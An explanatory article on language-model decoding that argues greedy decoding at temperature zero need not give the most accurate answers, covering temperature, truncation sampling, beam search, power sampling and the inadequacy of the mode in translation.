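# Why greedy decoding at temperature zero does not guarantee the most accurate answers from large language models

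## Greedy decoding, sampling and temperature

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a separate rule picks one. Temperature is a number that controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software in principle always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

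Many people who work with these models assume that temperature zero gives the most accurate answers. OpenAI tells developers in a help page on writing prompts that "the temperature of 0 is best" for most factual uses. In its documentation page *Temperature*, Cohere recommends values below 1 for tasks that have a "correct" answer. Anthropic advises staying close to 0 for analytical and multiple-choice work in the reference pages of its Ruby library. Roig (2026) calls the practice conventional wisdom in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*.

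It is reasonable to believe that greedy decoding gives the most accurate answers. A model learns its probabilities from a very large amount of text, so the token it ranks first is usually sensible, and randomly choosing another seems to risk an error. Measurements also give the belief some support. Roig found that temperature zero had the highest overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, which is a majority but far from all.

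Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, reviewed guides to prompting and found that they rarely cite evidence for the temperatures they recommend. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes the usual way of finding a good temperature as ad hoc trial for each application. Temperature zero probably appeals to people partly because its results are repeatable, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Anthropic also warns that results at 0.0 are not fully deterministic.

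### From scores to a token

At the end of its computation, the network outputs one raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, a fixed list of between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand tokens. The network compresses the text so far into a single vector, and each token's score is the inner product of that vector and the token's own vector (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*).

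A score can be any real number, including a negative one, so the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of 102, 101 and 100.

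Aboulalaâ cautions against the common description of a language model as a machine that predicts the next best word. The model outputs a probability for every possible token, and choosing one of them is a separate step that somebody has to specify. Greedy decoding is one way to choose, and the other main way is sampling, which draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into pieces whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities. A token with probability 0.45 takes up 45% of the line, so even if its piece is the longest and therefore the most likely to be hit, the dart misses it more often than not.

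Whichever rule applies, the software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again to get scores for the next position. Ordinary decoding never revises a token, and each token affects every later score, so one odd choice early on can skew the rest of the response.

### What temperature does to the probabilities

Temperature, written T, enters just before the softmax. The software divides every score by T:

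pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives these values, rounded:

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
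| 0.1 | above 0.9999 | below 0.0001 | practically 0 |

At T = 1, the division changes nothing, and sampling draws from the model's own distribution. Below 1, the gaps between scores widen and the top token becomes more likely. In the toy case, the top token is 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up at T = 1, 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit, so the top token's probability approaches 1 and sampling approaches greedy decoding. At exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so software instead picks the highest-scoring token. Above 1, the distribution flattens, and at very high temperatures all tokens become nearly equally likely.

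Applying a temperature T is equivalent to raising each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T, then rescaling them to add up to 1. For example, T = 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling. The order of the tokens stays the same, so the most likely token at T = 2 is also the most likely at T = 0.1. Temperature changes how often each token is sampled, but it adds no information about which one is right.

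The term "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where a cold system settles into its lowest-energy states and a hot one spreads over many, according to the University of New Mexico's teaching page *The temperature parameter* (2026). *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) credits the technique to a 1985 paper by Ackley and colleagues.

### Cutting off the tail

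At any temperature above zero, every token in the vocabulary has some chance of being selected, and most would make no sense at a given position. Aboulalaâ supposes that these nonsensical tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step. Over 500 tokens, the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰⁰, which is practically 1. This is the best argument against sampling from the full vocabulary, and probably part of why greedy decoding is considered safe.

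Developers can remove the tail of unlikely tokens before sampling, without going as far as greedy decoding. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and samples from them. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, does the same with the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

With the toy scores at T = 1, top-k with k = 2 drops the third token and leaves 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p with p = 0.9 gives the same result, because the first two tokens have a combined probability of 0.91. The two methods give different results when the shape of the distribution changes. After "The capital of France is", the model is nearly certain, so top-p may keep only one or two tokens, while top-k with k = 50 keeps 49 poor candidates alongside the good one. After the opening of a story, the distribution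 is flat, and a small k discards good candidates.

Temperature is usually applied before truncation. Any comparison of greedy decoding with sampling depends on the settings used for both steps. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) sampled at T = 1 with top-p at 1.0, which means no truncation. A test at T = 0.6 with p = 0.95 compares greedy decoding with much less random sampling.

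### Reasoning, and the limit on its length

When the response is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, greedy decoding returns the option with the highest probability. In most current uses, however, the model writes out its working before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) named this working a chain of thought, meaning the series of intermediate steps that leads to the final answer. The researchers elicited it by putting worked examples in the prompt.

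Developers train reasoning models to produce a chain of thought without such prompting. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek started with thousands of examples of a conversational thinking process, then improved the results with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes how such models, including OpenAI's o1, often write thousands of tokens before they answer. The decoding rule picks each of those tokens, and the final answer depends on all of them.

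Long responses also run into the token budget, the maximum number of tokens a response may use. OpenAI describes its version of the setting as a hard cutoff that does not affect how long the model tries to write. A response that reaches the limit stops, whether or not it has given an answer. *LEAPS* (2026), a test of how well models track information through long inputs, allowed reasoning models 16,000 extra tokens so that response length would not be an obstacle. Several models still ran out on some tasks. Qwen 3.5 30B, for example, was tracking balls under shuffled cups when its output ended in the middle of a swap.

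Tests normally count an unfinished response as wrong, however good its reasoning, so a decoding rule can affect accuracy by changing the length of responses. A known weakness of greedy decoding is that it can make a model repeat the same text until it reaches the token limit.

### Two kinds of accuracy

Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. With greedy decoding, the model gives one response to each question, so accuracy is the fraction of those responses that are correct.

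Sampling can give a different response each time, so a model has some probability of answering each question correctly. Single-sample accuracy is the average of these probabilities over all the questions, which is the accuracy a user can expect from asking each question once. Researchers estimate it by asking each question many times. Renze and Guven had their models attempt each problem ten times and averaged the results, while Song and colleagues drew up to 128 responses per question. Single-sample accuracy depends on the temperature, and at temperature zero it equals greedy accuracy.

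Greedy accuracy and single-sample accuracy can differ widely on a single question. Song and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics questions. A boy has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents will not sign him up again if the cost per class attended exceeds $10. The task is to find how many classes he can miss. He must attend at least six, so the answer is four. Qwen2-7B answered 4 with greedy decoding but was wrong in 89% of 128 sampled responses, with answers that included 1, 9 and 16. Greedy accuracy on this question is therefore 1, and single-sample accuracy is about 0.11. However, the greedy response reached the right number through faulty reasoning. It calculated a price of $6 per class and then subtracted that 6 from the ten classes.

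Sampling can also outscore greedy decoding. In *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), a small reasoning model scored 0.617 with greedy decoding and 0.733 at T = 0.6, largely because its greedy responses tended to loop or hit the length limit.

Such differences may partly cancel over a whole test. On two of Renze and Guven's ten exams, moving away from temperature zero significantly changed the scores on individual problems, but the average stayed about the same. They also found that the model was nearly always right or nearly always wrong on most questions, which left little room for the decoding rule to change the score.

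Published figures sometimes combine greedy and single-sample accuracy. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to model outputs, scores each question by the share of correct answers among eleven responses, one greedy and ten sampled at T = 1. This score is close to single-sample accuracy, with a small contribution from greedy accuracy. It differs from a majority vote, which samples several responses and returns only the most common final answer.

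### Four claims inside one belief

The argument for temperature zero links the most probable token to the correct answer through four separate claims. The guarantee holds only if all four are true, though greedy decoding may still do well on a particular test where one of them is false.

1. **The likeliest tokens make the likeliest text.** The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Greedy decoding makes each factor as large as it can at the moment of choosing, without regard to what the choice does to later factors. The difference can show up even in very short outputs. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), researchers had models rate general statements on numerical scales and compared the rating each model wrote under greedy decoding with the rating it held most probable. Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating for 95–99%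 of items, but another model, OLMo, did so for as few as 58%. One reason is that a model writes a number token by token, and the likeliest first token need not begin the likeliest number. (Small differences in how the two procedures split the prompt into tokens also contributed for some models.)

2. **The likeliest text is a good text.** Holtzman and colleagues identify this as the assumption behind every method that searches for the most probable continuation: that a model gives higher probability to text of higher quality.

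3. **The likeliest text carries the likeliest answer.** A model can reach the same answer through a great many different chains of thought. The probability of the answer is the sum over all of them, and the single most probable text may belong to a different answer.

4. **The likeliest answer is correct**, or at least correct more often than any other answer the model might give. Aboulalaâ points out that the training objective contains no term that refers to the world. It rewards a model for matching the text it learned from, so a high probability indicates that a statement is typical of such text, and a false statement can be typical.

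## The most probable token and the most probable text

The argument for temperature zero begins with the claim that the likeliest tokens make the likeliest text. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a text made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ:

p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", and the last token is a special one that ends the text. Greedy decoding would always produce the most probable text if the factors did not depend on earlier tokens, because the product is largest when each factor is largest. In a language model, the factors do depend on earlier tokens, so a greedy choice can leave only small factors for later steps.

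Suppose a model writes texts of two tokens. The first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Five tokens can follow A, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. Two can follow B, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Greedy decoding picks A and then the most probable token after it, which gives a text with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The most probable text is B followed by its most probable next token. Its probability is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, twice as high, but greedy decoding never returns it.

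B1 is the mode, the single most probable text. A is like a vague opening that many different continuations could follow, while B is like a specific opening that nearly determines the rest. A would lead to the mode only if its most probable continuation had a probability above 0.6.

A real response contains hundreds or thousands of such choices, and early ones can matter a great deal. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Forcing every response to open with the word "Alright" raised single-sample accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, even though the model wrote the rest itself.

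### Beam search

Beam search, which goes back to Lowerre's 1976 thesis on speech recognition, reduces the risk of a bad early choice by keeping several partial texts at once. The number it keeps is the beam width. At each step, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes, the software computes the probability of every possible next token after each partial text. It then keeps the extended texts with the highest total probability so far, up to the beam width.

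Beam search with a width of 1 is greedy decoding. With a width of 2, the search in the example keeps both A and B after the first step. The second step produces seven complete texts, and B1 scores highest, so the search returns the mode.

A beam of width 2 would still miss the most probable text if that text began with the third most probable token, and a wider beam can fail in the same way with a lower-ranked token. According to *Beyond Tokens*, beam search consistently finds more probable texts than greedy decoding but does not guarantee the most probable one. It works well in tasks such as translation, where the length of the output is fairly predictable. Aboulalaâ notes that, as of 2026, conversational systems largely no longer use it because it performs poorly on open-ended text.

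### Why exact search is hard

Checking every text to find the most probable one is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. In some simpler models, such as finite-state Markov models, the next token depends only on a bounded summary of the past, called the state. An algorithm can then find the most probable text by keeping only the best route to each state. A large language model's next token can depend on the whole preceding text, so this method does not apply.

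*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) proves a related result for recurrent networks, an older kind of language model. No algorithm can determine, for every such network, whether it assigns any text a probability above a given threshold. The proof constructs a network that simulates an arbitrary computer program and assigns some text a probability above 0.12 if and only if the program eventually stops. No algorithm can determine whether every program stops, so none can answer the question about probabilities for every network.

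The problem is difficult partly because some recurrent networks give probability to texts that never end. If the probabilities of all finite texts add up to 1, an algorithm can list the texts one by one and keep a running total. It stops when it finds a text above the threshold, or when the remaining probability is too small for any other text to be above it. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) proves that transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, meet this condition. The listing procedure therefore works for them in principle, but it could take an astronomically long time. Chen and colleagues found that the problem is NP-complete even when the search is limited to texts of moderate length, so an efficient solution would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has one.

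*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) gives a short proof that finding the most probable text is hard. The proof applies to the general class of models that write one token at a time and whose next-token probabilities are quick to compute, not only to recurrent networks. It starts from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and defines a model that writes m digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the digits satisfy the formula when read as truth values, the model ends the text. Otherwise it adds one more random token, with two equally likely options, which halves the probability of the text. The most probable text therefore spells out a solution to the formula whenever a solution exists. A method that always found the most probable text quickly could also quickly solve every formula of this kind, a classic problem with no known efficient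 method.

Both results concern the worst case, and a trained model answering an ordinary question may be much easier to search. A text's probability cannot rise as the text gets longer, so a search can drop any partial text that is less probable than the best complete text found so far. In the example, a search that opens B first finds B1 at 0.36. It then opens A and can drop all five continuations at once, because the best of them reaches only 0.18. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) describes this method for translation models, and *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) uses it to find the exact modes of LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters.

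The method needs a fairly probable complete text to compare against. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) gives the example of a translation with a probability of 1 in 5,000, which rules out an enormous number of alternatives. A long chain of thought is too improbable to be useful in this way. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 500-token response has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁸. A partial text could contain seven one-in-a-million tokens and still be more probable than that, so the method could not rule it out.

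Best-of-N sampling looks for a probable text with less computation, by drawing several samples and keeping the most probable one. In the example, four samples at T = 1 have a 1 − 0.64⁴, or about 83%, chance of including B1. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, drew 50 responses per question with seven models on six tasks, and found that the most probable of the 50 was often more accurate than the greedy response. Random sampling can therefore find more probable texts than greedy decoding does, provided that the samples' probabilities are compared afterwards.

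### Sharpening tokens and sharpening texts

Lowering the temperature might seem to favour the most probable text gradually, even if greedy decoding misses it. However, the usual temperature setting sharpens the distribution of each token separately. Sharpening the distribution over whole texts would mean applying the same power, 1/T, to the probability of each text and then rescaling. At T = 0.5, where both procedures square the probabilities, they give different results in the example:

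| Text | Probability at T = 1 | Per-token sampling at T = 0.5 | Whole-text sharpening at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 18% | 27.7% | 15.3% |
| A2 | 15% | 19.2% | 10.6% |
| A3 | 12% | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| A4 | 9% | 6.9% | 3.8% |
| A5 | 6% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| B1 | 36% | 30.4% | 61.1% |
| B2 | 4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Per-token sampling squares 0.6 and 0.4 and rescales them, giving A a probability of 0.69 and B 0.31. After B, the same calculation raises B1's probability from 0.9 to 0.99, so B1 comes up about 30% of the time. Whole-text sharpening instead squares B1's overall probability of 0.36 to get 0.1296, then divides by 0.2122, the sum of the squared probabilities of all seven texts. This gives B1 a probability of about 61%.

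The two procedures differ because of the rescaling. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) contains a short proof that they agree only if the rescaling factors of the individual steps multiply to the same number for every text. In the example they do not, because the squares of the five probabilities after A add up to 0.225, while the squares of the two after B add up to 0.82. Per-token sampling divides by these sums, so it raises the probability of texts that begin with A and cancels the disadvantage of spreading probability over many continuations.

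Whole-text sharpening keeps that disadvantage, picking B as the first token 62% of the time although the model gives B a probability of only 40%. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) states more generally that whole-text sharpening favours tokens whose continuations are more concentrated. To choose the next token correctly, the method needs information about the possible continuations, which ordinary decoding never computes.

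The gap widens as the temperature falls. At T = 0.25, per-token sampling produces B1 about 16% of the time and whole-text sharpening about 90%. At T = 0.1, the figures are 1.7% and 99.9%. In this example, lowering the temperature of per-token sampling from T = 1 makes the most probable text steadily rarer. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) show in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for texts of two tokens.

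### Karan and Du's sampler

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Your Base Model is Smarter Than You Think*, tried to sample from the sharpened whole-text distribution, which they call the power distribution. Their exponent is α = 1/T, and they found that α = 4 worked best. Nobody can compute the sum over all texts that the rescaling requires, so they used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two texts, in which the unknown sum cancels out.

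The sampler works as follows:

1. It writes a block of tokens at low temperature.
2. It picks a random position in the text so far, keeps everything before that position, and rewrites the rest at low temperature.
3. It compares the old and new versions by their sharpened probabilities, corrected for how likely the rewriting step was to produce each one. If the new version scores higher, the sampler accepts it. If it scores lower, the sampler accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two scores.
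4. After ten such attempts it adds the next block and repeats the process on the longer text.

In the two-token example at T = 0.5, the sampler always accepts a rewrite from A1 to B1 but accepts a rewrite from B1 to A1 only 27% of the time. Over many attempts, the proportions of the texts approach those in the last column of the table above.

Karan and Du tested three small models on 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH500), 164 programming problems (HumanEval) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They also compared the results with versions of the same models that they had trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy in percent:

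| Model and test | Sampling at T = 1 | Low temperature | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
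| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling beat low-temperature sampling in all nine cases, by between 1.5 and 14.7 points. The gains Karan and Du emphasise, such as 51.9 points for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval, are larger because they are measured against sampling at T = 1. The comparison with reinforcement learning is weakest for Phi-3.5-mini, whose HumanEval score fell after training. The table has no column for greedy decoding, so it does not directly show whether power sampling beats temperature zero.

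The method takes a lot of computation because the sampler keeps generating text that it then discards. For the average MATH500 response of 679 tokens, it generates about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This multiple grows in proportion to response length, so with the same settings a response ten times as long would need about 88 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The sampler is also slow because its attempts have to run one after another.

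### Faster versions and criticism

Several groups published faster versions in 2026. *Scalable Power Sampling* estimates how promising each candidate token is by generating sample continuations, and cuts the delay more than tenfold. *Power-SMC* runs many partial texts in parallel and periodically copies the ones with the highest weights. It is 7 to 40 times faster than Karan and Du's sampler and matched or beat its accuracy in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. Zhou and colleagues kept the original sampler but rewrite from points where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises, because a random position usually falls in the middle of a calculation, long after the solution's strategy is set. This was more accurate than Karan and Du's version, and in most settings also beat best-of-N with a similar number of tokens.

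Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison with greedy decoding that Karan and Du's table lacks. On MATH-500, power sampling was ahead of greedy decoding for all three of their models, by 1.7 to 3.9 points. On AIME, it was not consistently better:

| Model and test | Greedy decoding | Sampling at T = 0.6 | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
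| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 |

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points and most of these gaps are small. Still, greedy decoding did at least as well in three of the four cases and almost as well in the fourth. Compared with ordinary sampling, power sampling nearly doubled the share of AIME responses that gave no final answer, from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%. Longer responses make it harder for a limited number of rewrites to reach the intended distribution.

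Power sampling can make a majority vote less accurate even when it improves single responses. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found that it lowered majority-vote accuracy in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points, because a correct answer may get its votes from many texts of moderate probability.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether the samplers draw from the sharpened distribution. In Power-SMC, the 64 parallel texts soon descended from only six distinct beginnings, and changing α barely changed the probability of the results. Karan and Du's sampler behaved much like a search that accepts a rewrite whenever it is more probable. A simple alternative, which kept and copied the most probable of 16 partial texts every 64 tokens, scored 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared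 with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from selecting probable texts, whether or not the selection follows the sharpened distribution.

Talwar and colleagues then trained models to imitate the sharpened distribution directly, and these models came much closer to it than the samplers did. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is trained to follow instructions, this scored highest of all the methods they tried, with 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, against 75.4% and 35.1% for low-temperature sampling. With Phi-3.5-mini, it scored 43.6% on MATH500, behind Power-SMC at 46.6%. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed and the responses became too short. Each additional token multiplies the text's probability by at most 1, so short texts tend to be more probable, and a model that follows the sharpened distribution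 closely can end up writing very little.

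## The most probable text and a good text

Greedy decoding often misses the mode, the single most probable text. Missing it hurts accuracy only if the mode is a good text, which the argument for temperature zero also assumes. Researchers tested that assumption by computing the exact modes of several models. Many of the modes were useless, and a large share contained no words.

### A biased coin and the typical set

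Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and somebody flips it 100 times. Heads is more likely on every flip, so the most probable sequence, or mode, is 100 heads. Greedy choices find the mode here because the flips are independent. The all-heads sequence has a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰, so the mode is about 11 million times as probable.

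Even so, practically nobody will ever flip 100 heads in a row with this coin. About 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences contain exactly 60 heads, and their combined probability is about 8%. For sequences with 50 to 70 heads, it is about 97%. The mode, all heads, is more probable than any other single sequence, but it is very different from almost every sequence the coin produces.

In information theory, the surprisal of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, using base 2, heads has a surprisal of 0.74 bits and tails 1.32, so the expected surprisal is 0.97 bits per flip. The typical set is, roughly, the set of sequences whose average surprisal is close to this expected value. In a long run of flips, it has nearly all of the probability. The all-heads sequence averages 0.74 bits per flip, so it falls outside the typical set.

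Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove a similar result for language models in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*. As a sampled text gets longer, its average surprisal approaches the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions. Entropy is the next token's expected surprisal under the model. The most probable token's surprisal is never above the entropy, so greedy text tends to be less surprising than the model's own samples.

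An untypical text can still be good. The best strategy for guessing each of the 100 flips is to guess heads every time, which gets 60 right on average, compared with 52 for guesses drawn from a second coin with the same bias. But all heads is not a realistic example of 100 flips. Whether a language model's most probable text is good also depends on the task, and has to be checked.

### Empty translations

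Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested whether the most probable text is a good text in machine translation. They used a transformer trained on English and German text to translate all 2,169 sentences of a news test set into German, and found the most probable translation of each sentence with the exact search method from the previous section. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores the overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

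| Method | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty text, which consists only of the token that ends the output. Short texts tend to be more probable, and the empty text needs only one improbable token. If a model gives the empty text a probability of 0.001 and each token of a good 20-token translation a probability of 0.7, the good translation is less probable, at about 0.0008.

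The problem was worst for long sentences, and the most probable translation was empty for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens. With a larger and better model, it was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences. Greedy decoding and beam search gave reasonable translations because they missed the most probable one. A narrow search rarely finds the empty translation because ending the text immediately is an improbable first step.

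Stahlberg and Byrne also required exact search to match the length of the human translation. On the 48% of the test set used for this experiment, it scored 37.9, slightly ahead of beam search at 37.0. The most probable text of the right length was therefore good, but a real translation system does not know the right length in advance. Dividing each text's log-probability by its length, a common correction, gave exact search a score of 36.4, no better than ordinary beam search.

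### Probability spread over many texts

Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the translation models were at fault. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put much of the blame on searching for the most probable translation, called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and drew 1,000 samples at T = 1 for each sentence.

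On sentences similar to the training data, the 1,000 samples covered an average of 16.4% to 57.8% of the total probability, depending on the languages. On separate test sets, they covered 6.9% to 9.1% for German and less than 1% for Sinhala and Nepali. For 87% of the Sinhala test sentences, all 1,000 English translations were different from one another.

The samples for most source sentences never included the empty text, and for the rest it appeared 1.2 times per 1,000 samples on average. It can still be the most probable text because the rest of the probability is divided among so many others. In length and choice of words, the samples were mostly closer to human translations than the output of beam search was, which was usually too short.

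Eikema and Aziz call the mode's failure to represent good translations "the inadequacy of the mode". They argue that the most probable translations have so little of the total probability that the mode is essentially arbitrary. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the length-matched translations that Stahlberg and Byrne found were good even though they were less probable than the empty text.

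### The probability of human text

In translation, the source sentence limits the output. Holtzman and colleagues studied open-ended writing, which is much less constrained. They had GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens that continued the openings of web documents. Then they measured the perplexity of each kind of text under the model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, and its inverse is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

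| Text | Perplexity | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 8% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 67% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 68% |
| Sampling at T = 1 | 22.73 | 4% |
| Sampling at T = 0.9 | 10.25 | 10% |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 8% |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced bland and often repetitive text. The model assigned the human text a far lower probability than the beam-search output, which does not support the explanation that beam search had missed better text with an even higher probability. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing regularly includes words that a reader could not have predicted.

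Sampling at T = 1, by contrast, produced text that was less probable than human writing and often incoherent, because it drew too many tokens from the unreliable tail of the distribution. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) found that the surprisal of each word in human text tends to be close to the entropy of the next-word distribution at that point, as one would expect of text from the typical set. Eikema and Aziz also cite an experiment on open-ended text in which people's ratings rose with a text's probability up to a point and then fell.

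### Why a narrow beam can beat an exact search

If the most probable text is often bad, a wider beam should eventually make the output worse. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) tested this in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* on 1,000 sentences with an English-to-French model. Beam search scored 36.42 BLEU at a width of 5, 32.83 at 100 and 14.66 at 500.

"If Beam Search Is the Answer, What Was the Question?" suggests that a narrow beam does well because it favours evenly spread surprisal as well as high probability. Cognitive scientists have proposed that human speakers also prefer to spread surprisal evenly. In "the family that you cook for", for example, the word "that" is optional, but including it spreads the information over one more word.

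Meister and colleagues prove that greedy decoding is equivalent to an exact search that maximises the text's log-probability minus λ times a penalty, when λ is large enough. To compute the penalty, take the gap between each token's surprisal and that of the most probable token at that step, square it, and sum over the text.

In the two-token example from the previous section, B1 has a probability of 0.36 and the greedy text A1 has 0.18, so B1 starts with an advantage of 0.69 in natural log probability. However, B1 opens with a token of probability 0.4 when one of 0.6 was available, which adds a penalty of 0.16λ. A1 has no penalty, so it scores higher once λ is above about 4.2.

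An empty translation is an extreme case, because its one token has very high surprisal, and the penalty rules it out. With the best penalty Meister and colleagues tried, the BLEU score at a beam width of 500 was 36.35, almost the same as with a narrow beam. They also found that translations with more uneven surprisal had lower BLEU scores. This is fairly good evidence for translation, but they did not test open-ended writing.

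Narrow beams still work well for translation with large language models. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that a beam of width 5 consistently gave better translations than sampling at T = 0.7, but was much slower. In *Salute the Classic* (2024), widening the beam of a fine-tuned model increased the word overlap with human translations but barely changed how well the meaning matched.

### Bad modes from a little bad data

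*MAP's not dead yet* argues that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode if a tiny share of its training text is bad. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally likely good translations, but in a fraction ε of training cases, one of 10 equally likely bad texts appears instead. Each good translation then has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each bad text ε/10, so the mode is a good translation as long as ε is below one third.

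A scientific paper could have 2¹⁰⁰ possible abstracts, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ on the share of bad training examples. If even one training example in a trillion is bad, a perfect model's most probable text is one of the 10 bad texts, although sampling from the model would produce only about one bad text in a trillion samples.

The most probable text can also be better than a sampled one. Suppose the training data consists of good 100-word stories, but each word has a 10% chance of a spelling error. A sampled story would have about 10 errors, and only about 1 in 38,000 would have none. The most probable story would have no errors, because the correct spelling of each word is more probable than any misspelling. Searching for the most probable text therefore protects against errors that vary from text to text, but it is vulnerable to errors that take the same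 form each time, such as an empty output or a copy of the prompt.

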